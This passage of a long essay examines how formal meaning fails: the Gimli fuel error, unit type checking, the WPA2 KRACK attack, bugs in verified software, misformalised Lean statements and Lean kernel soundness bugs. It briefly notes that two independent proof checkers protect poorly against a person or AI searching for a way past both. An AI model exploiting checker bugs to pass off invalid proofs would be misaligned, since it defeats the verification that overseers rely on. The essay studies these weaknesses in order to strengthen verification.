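The fueller rounded the figure up and pumped 5,000 litres. This left the aircraft with about 10,200 kg of fuel, less than half of what it needed. The captain had checked the sums on his own calculator and told the others that they looked "mathematically correct", which they were. In Ottawa he asked for another measurement as a check. He multiplied 11,430 litres by 1.78, the figure the fueller there gave him, and got more than 20,000. One mechanic remembered the result as 20,000 "units of fuel", and another testified that the captain never said what the number stood for. The result matched what the crew expected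 because they had made the same mistake both times.

Both engines ran out of fuel on the way to Edmonton. The captain, a skilled glider pilot, landed the airliner on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

The name "specific gravity" probably added to the confusion. Strictly, specific gravity is the ratio of a substance's density to that of water, so it has no unit, and anyone who asks for it has no reason to check the unit. The figure 1.77 was also correct for most of the fleet, and apparently nobody had told the fuellers that the 767 needed a different one. The pilots who flew the same aircraft out of Edmonton that morning had done the conversion correctly because their captain knew the factor should be around 0.8.

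Lockwood, a judge, calls it "simplistic and inaccurate" to blame the accident on a metric mix-up. Air Canada's own rules prohibited taking off with all the gauges blank, and the airline had not trained anyone to do this calculation for the 767 or clearly assigned it to anyone. But he notes in his recommendations that Air Canada had since changed its charts so that nobody had to convert litres to kilograms by hand.

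### Making units part of the language

Programs usually store a physical quantity as a bare number and leave the unit to the programmer's memory or a separate document. *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) blames this habit for the loss of the orbiter, which an automatic multiplication by about 4.448 might have saved. Computer scientists have responded by making the unit part of a value's type, which determines what a program can do with the value. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) calls Microsoft's language F# the best-known example, and describes a tool that instead reads units from comments in existing programs. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, cites a survey that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems, and mentions a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by dividing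 by a million instead of multiplying.

A dimension check tests whether a quantity is a length, a time, a force and so on. It would stop a program from adding a speed to a temperature, but the orbiter's file would have passed, because pound-seconds and newton-seconds are both units of impulse. In Allen's small formal language, the two units have different types, so a program can't add them or use one in place of the other unless the programmer writes an explicit conversion. The language allows conversions only between units of the same dimension.

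The basic theorem about such a checker is that a program's results can't depend on the size of the units. If we record every length in the thruster example in centimetres instead of metres, the number for the impulse becomes 100 times larger and the mass stays the same, so dividing impulse by mass gives a velocity 100 times larger, as it should. Allen proves that this holds for every well-typed program without conversions or built-in amounts, such as a fixed length of one metre. If the program contains conversions, the guarantee covers only changes that rescale all units of the same dimension together. He checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

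This theorem alone would not have exposed the orbiter's error. It covers consistent changes of unit, but the file had one quantity on the wrong scale and the rest on the right one. A type checker would accept the file, because the same numbers could describe a different spacecraft.

In Allen's language, the programmer also has to declare the conversion factors, for example that a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 metres. If the programmer also declares by mistake that a yard is 0.9 metres, the checker rejects the declarations, because 3 × 0.3048 is 0.9144. But if the only mistake is typing 0.3408 for the foot, and no other declaration links feet or yards to metres, the checker finds no conflict and accepts the declarations. Every conversion from feet to metres then comes out about 12% too long.

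A unit checker could well have saved the orbiter. If SM_FORCES had labelled its output as pound-seconds and the checker had enforced the interface specification, the program would not have compiled until someone added the conversion. But the checker would have had to cover the file as well as the programs. Checking each program separately would have missed the error, because one correctly produced pound-seconds, the other correctly used newton-seconds, and the file passed between them contained only numbers, without unit labels.

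The same gap exists wherever a value first enters the system. The thruster figures came from the manufacturer. If a programmer had typed in 0.2 and labelled it newtons, every later step would have been well typed but still wrong. At Montreal, a fuel program could have required a density in kilograms per litre, and somebody could still have typed 1.77. The units would have checked, because litres multiplied by kilograms per litre give kilograms. A program that required the unit along with the number would have done better, provided that the fueller knew the unit. A sanity check would have worked too, since jet fuel floats on water and a litre of it can't weigh more than about a kilogram. But somebody has to know that fact about fuel and write it into the program as a domain assumption.

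### Wrong from the start

Neither accident involved the kind of splintering seen with the diamond maximizer. Engineers understood thrusters and orbits the same way before and after the loss of the orbiter, and the meaning of a pound-second didn't change. The link between the number and the impulse was wrong from the first file SM_FORCES wrote, and the only correct repair was to multiply by 4.448. That repair didn't require a value judgement, unlike deciding whether carbon-14 diamond counts, or a trade-off between dangers, unlike choosing when an airliner should unlock its reversers.

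Testing can also catch a link that is wrong from the start before it causes harm. Before launch, someone could have run SM_FORCES on a thruster firing of known strength and compared the output with the interface specification. The NASA investigators found no evidence that anyone had completed such an end-to-end test. Tests offer much less protection against a link that breaks later, because it may still work when tested.

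Gimli is a less clear-cut case. Multiplying by the fueller's figure had worked for a fleet that used pounds, and it stopped working when a new kind of aircraft arrived, much as "count red" and "count cubes" gave the same answer until the blue cube appeared. But the new aircraft didn't make anyone unsure what a kilogram of fuel was. The right figure for the 767 had always been about 0.8, not 1.77.

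A unit's meaning can also change after a program is written. In 1959, as Allen recounts, the United States and five other English-speaking countries adopted a common yard, which changed the American one by two parts in a million. American surveyors kept the old foot until the end of 2022, so a map coordinate of one million feet shifts by about two feet depending on which foot the surveyor used. A program written in 1958 could have had the right conversion factor for every American measurement and passed every test. A few years later, "foot" in a data file could mean either of two lengths, and a user had to know who had made the measurement, and when, to tell which one it was.

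## Verified software that failed while its proofs held

Researchers proved in 2005 that Wi-Fi's key exchange was secure, and in 2017 two other researchers broke the encryption without contradicting anything in the proof. This failure is harder for a defender of formal methods to answer than those of the A320 and the Mars orbiter. Nobody had formally verified the A320's landing logic or the software that handled the orbiter's thruster data, so a defender could reply that proofs exist to prevent such failures.

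### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. A laptop and a router start from a shared secret, such as the network's password, and agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, the "four-way handshake". Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, describe the steps, which in simplified form are:

1. The router sends a random number.
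2. The laptop picks a random number of its own, derives the key from both numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number to the router.
3. The router derives the same key and tells the laptop to go ahead.
4. The laptop installs the key and sends a confirmation, after which the router installs the key too.

After a laptop derives a key, it must install the key before it can encrypt traffic with it. Installation also sets a packet counter to zero. The counter goes up by one with each packet, and the key and counter value together determine the keystream, a string of bits that hides the packet's contents.

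He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, analysed the handshake (802.11i is the standard behind WPA2). In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green summarises their result: the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker can tamper with messages and replay them. Other cryptographers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key. In the notation used for the zoo turnstile, privacy depends on two conditions:

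the key stays secret, no counter value repeats under it ⊢ the traffic stays private

The handshake proof established the first condition, but nobody had proved the second for the protocol as a whole. For a long time this didn't seem to matter. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that for more than a decade the only known attack on the handshake was guessing the password.

### Installing the same key twice

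Mathy Vanhoef, then at KU Leuven in Belgium, was finishing another paper when he reread the Wi-Fi code of the operating system OpenBSD and wondered what would happen if it called its key-installing function twice. He and Frank Piessens developed this idea into the key-reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

The attacker sits between the laptop and the router, lets the first three messages through and blocks the fourth. By then the laptop has installed the key and starts sending packets. The router has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again, as the protocol requires when messages get lost. The laptop then reinstalls the key, which resets the counter to zero, so its next packets reuse the keystream of its first ones.

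A four-bit example shows why reuse is harmful. To encrypt, the laptop flips each bit of the message where the keystream has a 1.

| | Message | Keystream | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the key is reinstalled | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| After the key is reinstalled | 0011 | 1011 | 1000 |

If the attacker can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a routine request that every laptop sends, comparing 0110 with 1101 reveals the keystream, 1011. Applying the keystream to 1000 then gives the second message, 0011, so the attacker can read it without learning the key.

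The properties that He and colleagues had proved therefore still held. The key was secret, and the attacker could not impersonate either device during the handshake. Their model had no event for installing a key, so it could not express the requirement that a device install each key only once. They had considered the resending of lost messages. They wrote that their proof held for a variety of ways of recovering from failures, and it did, because resending the third message doesn't reveal the key.

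Android 6 phones were worse off. Following a remark in the standard, their software erased the key from memory after first installing it, so the second installation put in an all-zero key. The negotiated key was still secret, but the phone was no longer using it.

Green's explanation is that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two combined. He thinks that's because the number of cases to analyse grows exponentially with the number of parts. A reader who verifies code for a living disagreed, arguing that combining the proofs was easy and that the standards body would have found the bug if it had required a proof before approving the protocol.

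Later events suggest that it was possible but not easy. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, supported only by informal arguments, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. It covers key installation, message resending and even a power-saving mode that had looked irrelevant to security. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter value, whereas models of this type traditionally assumed perfect encryption. The attacks appear in the model when it includes no countermeasures. Using an automated prover, Cremers and colleagues proved that, with certain countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Formal analysis could therefore deal with the problem, but only after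 somebody reading code had shown what the model needed to contain.

### A compression library with a proof

The 2005 work on WPA2 concerned a protocol on paper, and Cremers and colleagues describe it as proof sketches. lean-zip, from 2026, is a working program with proofs that a computer has checked. Ten AI agents wrote it without human help as a new version of zlib, a widely used compression library. They wrote both the program and its proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems is, in simplified notation,

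decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

for every compression level and every piece of data d smaller than one gigabyte. No amount of testing could cover that many inputs.

The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it may not apply to a file from a stranger. It would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so on its own it doesn't guarantee that files get smaller or that other programs can open them. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format and its checksums.

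*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author had Claude, an AI agent, attack the lean-zip library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude then used fuzzing, running the code on masses of generated inputs and watching for errors. It ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two faults.

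One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the header first. The agents had not proved anything about this part of lean-zip.

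The other was in the runtime that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because each array needs 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. But the computer does this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2^64. If a header gives n as 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the sum is

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads the file into them as if they had room for 2^64 − 1. Anything that doesn't fit overwrites other memory, which is a classic way for attackers to take over a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the fault, and a five-line program could trigger it. When the post appeared, a fix was awaiting approval.

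If the archive reader had compared the header with the file's size, it would have rejected the malicious ZIP before the runtime made its faulty calculation. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault.

### Was it a bug in a proved program?

The post's title suggests that it was, but the text acknowledges that both faults lay outside what the proofs cover, and calls the clean result for the application code the remarkable part. Lean's developers have kept to the stronger description. Their slides from June 2026 say that an AI converted the library to produce lean-zip and "proved the code correct". The slides show a later version of the theorem, which lets the caller choose the maximum output size and drops the fixed one-gigabyte limit, but still covers only compression and decompression.

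The title misrepresents the theorem, since no input contradicted it. But the title still seems a reasonable reply to the claim "proved the code correct", because anyone who opens an archive with lean-zip relies on the archive reader and the runtime as well as the two functions the theorem covers.

The clean result from the 105 million fuzzing runs is good evidence for Lean's memory safety but weaker evidence for the value of the round-trip theorem. The fuzzing tools were looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean rules out most memory errors whether or not anybody proves a theorem about the program. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs when it wrote its assessment, credited the result to Lean's type system. The tools would not have caught a decompressor that silently returned the wrong data.

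### Three verified distributed systems

A single library can't show how common such faults are. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent, even if messages go missing or arrive late. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that duplicated network packets, reordered them and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

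| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

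Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In one case Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could lose data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its developers connected it to one that can drop and duplicate packets. An old update could then arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one.

One bug appeared in code that came directly from a verified source. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory the function would need.

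The most interesting case is IronFleet, whose specification didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and if the request is "add 1 to the counter", carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification didn't exclude duplicates but denied that this was a bug. They had aimed to prove linearizability, a standard condition under which a group of servers behaves like a single one, and as they understood the term, it didn't include carrying out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues thought that users would expect it to. While the filter works, the program satisfies both readings, so its behavior doesn't distinguish them.

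The build tool had a cruder bug. It read the verifier's first status message and stopped before the next one, which would have reported that the prover had crashed. As a result, it accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The prover was in fact crashing, because someone had packaged it with the wrong libraries.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports, 555 in all, from four unverified systems in real use. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They warn against comparing these counts directly with those for the verified systems, since the unverified systems are much larger, do far more and have many more users. Protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the reports, so ruling them out by proof would have prevented few of the reported bugs. About 70% concerned data storage and management tools, and the verified systems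 didn't include most such features.

People drew different lessons from the study as soon as it came out. In a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Faria (2017) objected that quoting the 16 bugs alone was misleading, because none of them was in a verified protocol. Jones (2017), who had posted the quotation, conceded this but replied that verification should be compared with other methods given the same resources. The study can't settle how they compare, because it didn't measure what the same effort spent on testing would have achieved.

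### Random programs for compilers

An earlier experiment offers a better comparison, because the verified program and the unverified ones had to do the same task. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the machine. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in the language C. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard defines no result. Its programs also could not depend on how a compiler handled 52 other kinds, for which the standard allows a choice.

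"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a popular compiler, mistranslated a function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, was among those tested, and Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to it. Yang and colleagues found these in parts of CompCert without proofs, but some still made it produce wrong code. In a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), Yang and colleagues call it striking that the middle of CompCert, which rearranges a program to make it faster, had none of the bugs they had found in that part of every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the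 only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

This is probably the best evidence that proofs remove bugs. Yang and colleagues still thought a verified compiler needed testing, because its proof depends on descriptions of the C language and the processor that are complicated enough to contain mistakes.

### Verified cryptography in 2026

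Verified code has since moved from research into everyday software. Firefox and Linux both use cryptographic code from a verified library called HACL*. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), who helped create the library, looks back on nine years of its use. A tool generates 135,000 lines of executable code from the library's 245,000 lines of verified source. The library also has 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified code, for example on processors that store the bytes of a number in a different order.

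Bhargavan is also chief research scientist at Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two of the company's newer libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these is almost identical to the WPA2 failure. A 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library then encrypted new messages with old counter values. Another caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

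The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, explains three of them (CE Labs is another name for Cryspen). All three concern ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits. It later expands each stored value x by multiplying it by 3,329/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. To do this in whole-number arithmetic, one adds half the divisor, 2^(d−1), to 3,329x, then divides by 2^d and drops the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs to the compression step.

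| d | Stored value x | Correct result | Specification's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas give different results for every input. This is true of the smaller sizes in use, but at d = 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values. The specification was still wrong, but the program that people ran used the correct formula. A separate project, *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, reports about ten million test runs in which libcrux's results matched those of the other implementations tested.

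If the running code was right and the specification wrong, a proof that they matched should have failed, but the build system accepted it without checking it. The same build setting hid a false lemma that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The build skipped the slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned them back on, although the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

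On 12 February 2026, in the same article that reviews HACL*, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published its three examples the same day as a rebuttal. They were partly talking about different things, since none of the three examples made a running program give a wrong answer. But Bhargavan also wrote that the team accepts no change to the code until it passes verification again, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips proofs. Kobeissi's firm sells security audits and was in open conflict with Cryspen, so it had a motive to exaggerate the faults, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified library and found the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how carefully each project documented its limits and reran its proofs.

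### Three ways to fail around a proof

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the Fonseca paper, gives reasons why verified systems can have bugs, and most of the faults above fall under one of them.

| What was wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The property was wrong, or nobody had stated it | WPA2's handshake proof didn't cover key installation; lean-zip's archive reader had no theorems; IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates; ML-KEM's specification rounded wrongly |
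| An assumption about the environment was false | Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network; Verdi assumed that requests arrive whole |
| The trusted base had a fault | Lean's runtime reserved too little memory; IronFleet's build tool accepted everything; libcrux's build skipped proofs |

The false assumptions about the environment are like the worn damper at the zoo. A fault in the trusted base can mean that the program doesn't run as assumed in the proof, or that the proof was never valid. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) describes another possible fault in the trusted base. Cryspen's tool translates a program into a second language and verifies the translated program, so if the translation is wrong, the proof is about a different program.

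Some faults fit in more than one row. Key reinstallation counts as a missing property because the handshake proof didn't include a property that would have ruled it out. It also counts as a false assumption about the environment, because the encryption proofs assumed that counter values never repeat, and the handshake is part of the environment in which the encryption works. Anyone who joins two verified parts therefore has to check that whatever one part assumes about the other has been proved.

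Fonseca and colleagues suggest why verified parts still do so well. A verified part violates its stated property only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it. In ML-KEM's rounding formula, the specification and the build system were both at fault, but the code was right, so users came to no harm. Code outside the proofs lacks this protection, so a single mistake there can cause a failure.

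AI is now making proofs cheap. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that produced the internal specifications and proofs for a widely used library in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's developers had reported that the same task took three people five months. CryptoProver started from a trusted library and from contracts that stated what each public function should do, and the paper describes writing such requirements as the last major task left to humans. The contracts cover only whether the functions return the right results. A function can meet its contract and still take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker who measures the difference may be able to work out the key.

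## Machine-checked mathematics: does the formal statement say what was meant?

Pure mathematics should be the easiest place to keep a formal term attached to its meaning, because it needs no domain assumptions about how sensors, thrusters or network packets behave. The only link that can still fail is the one between a formal statement and the idea its author had in mind, and it fails more often than one might expect. Mathematicians have worked out how to check this link, and in November 2026 they applied those checks to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in their field.

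### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, the language also used for lean-zip and Allen's proofs about units. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

The author of a formal proof has to write the statement first. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers: if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean one might write

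`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

where ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers and → means "implies". Lean compiles this line without complaint, but it isn't Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's ℕ contains 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, uses this slip as a warning in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

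Lean then expands the proof into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In Lean's logic, each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that it has the right type, much like checking that an impulse is in newton-seconds. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, including any beyond the three standard ones.

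The kernel doesn't check the statement against what Fermat meant, so whether anybody notices a mistake depends on whether it makes the statement too strong or too weak. The line above is too strong. Nobody can prove it, and an AI that tries will eventually return the counterexample with the zeros. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice because the proof still goes through.

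*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, found several kinds of error. One statement omitted a condition the result needs, that a space is finite-dimensional. Another asked for an inequality but left out the second half of the problem, determining when the two sides are equal. Some had contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows. Others subtracted natural numbers, which in Lean gives 0 whenever the result would otherwise be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. This makes "if x − y = 0, then x = y" false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true for the integers.

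### The easier version of an Erdős problem

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, as Quanta Magazine notes, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean statement of problem 124 by itself.

The problem starts from a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals. The total must be at least 1, and here it is exactly that, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now pool the powers of all the bases. Can one write every sufficiently large number as a sum of powers from the pool, using each at most once? The answer could depend on where the powers start:

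| Version | Exponents allowed | Pool for bases 3, 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's | 0 and up | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … |
| Original paper, 1996 | 1 and up, or any later start | 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … |

(The original version also requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases.)

With the ones included, the proof takes a few lines. Let x be any power in the pool. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The reciprocals 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, so the smaller powers from all the bases add up to at least x − 1. If those smaller powers can make every number up to their sum, adding x to the pool therefore leaves no gap. Starting from the ones and repeating this step for each larger power covers every whole number. Without the ones, the pool can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, so the argument has no starting point.

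Bloom assessed the proof in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn started in 2025 on the Lean community's chat server. He accepted it as a correct solution to a question that Erdős had asked in at least one source, but thought the question was about as hard as a competition problem. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. The kernel had correctly verified every step from the statement to the conclusion. If there is an error, it is in the line that lets the exponent be 0.

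It's not certain that anyone made a mistake. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswrote it. He also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his coauthors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant the easy version. Whether there was a mistake depends on what Erdős intended in 1997, which checking the proof again won't reveal.

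Problem 741 is closer to splintering. It involves the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the proportion of whole numbers in the set. The even numbers have a density of one half. But the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 55.6% of the numbers up to 1,999 and only 11.1% of those up to 9,999, and the proportion keeps swinging between about these values for ever. This set has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no exact density. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved the first part of problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the version with lower density remains open. The word "density" in the informal problem therefore had three reasonable readings, with different results so far.

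### How often formal statements miss

Several groups have counted errors in collections of formal statements:

| Collection | What reviewers found |
|---|---|
| miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics | Errors in about 40% of the formal statements |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* | Mistakes in 11, after people had written and reviewed them |
| Formal Conjectures, 3,604 statements | 511 corrections by 2 October 2026 |
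| 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code | About 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem |

The figure for miniF2F comes from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025). The next two come from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), and the last from Buzzard, who adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems. The numbers aren't comparable. For instance, one statement may need several corrections and others may contain errors nobody has found, so the 511 corrections don't give an error rate of 14%.

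The *Annals* result is the most informative because careful people were working on 50 statements they intended to publish. They had AI models audit each one, and 22% turned out to be wrong. The audit also found 7 papers whose published theorem was false as written, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption. Human readers supply such assumptions without noticing, so a faithful translation of the printed sentence would have been false. The team fixed the problems before release, and nobody has reported another misformalisation since. By October, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements, which is further evidence that those 40 are at least not too strong.

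The risk depends on what a statement is about. *OEIS Open* (2026) rates it as fairly low for conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly need only integers and elementary operations. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is at the other extreme. An AI system from the company Axiom proved it in Lean in 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

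That is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If someone had garbled the definition of a group on the list, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if an entry on the list were too broad, the theorem would only become easier to prove. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

AI has made reading the formal statement a larger share of the work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human labour. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. In both cases, a mathematician has to read the statement just as carefully to check that it says what was meant.

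### When the checker is at fault

In all these examples the kernel was right about the proofs, but in July 2026 it was wrong about one. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with the help of AI, that had no gaps and that the kernel accepted.

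Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had happened in an August postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A nested one refers to itself inside another type, like a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. When such a definition had a parameter it didn't really use, the kernel failed to type-check part of the definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

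The formal Collatz conjecture had a clear meaning and needed no correction. The fault was in the trusted base, as with the memory bug in the Lean runtime that affected lean-zip. In Problem 124, by contrast, the kernel worked but the statement was questionable. The repairs also differ, because the developers could add the missing check to the kernel without asking what Collatz had intended. Anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel.

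The bug was still serious. Three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug (Lean, 2026), which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that one only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. The Collatz bug worked even against Comparator. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't share the bug, but according to Lean's release notes, Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which had been fixed by then. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against a person or AI looking for a way past both.

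In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an error outside Lean's kernel could make Lean accept an invalid proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty string. Its logical definition does, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof can use both versions, the second through a command called `native_decide`, which accepts the compiled program's result without checking it in the kernel. Together they imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows in a few lines.

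The firm found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and another contributor removed the remaining disagreement within five days. A careful reader could have rejected the proof even before the repair, because `native_decide` adds an axiom, so Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed four instead of the standard three.

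### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no written version that a person could read. Eight days earlier Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such release: whether the Lean statement means what the mathematicians meant, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises these questions.

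The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answered all four. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that its final theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The comparison matters because a long file can redefine a term halfway through and prove something trivial under a famous name. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the Comparator tool guards against this by requiring every definition a statement depends on to match a trusted copy.

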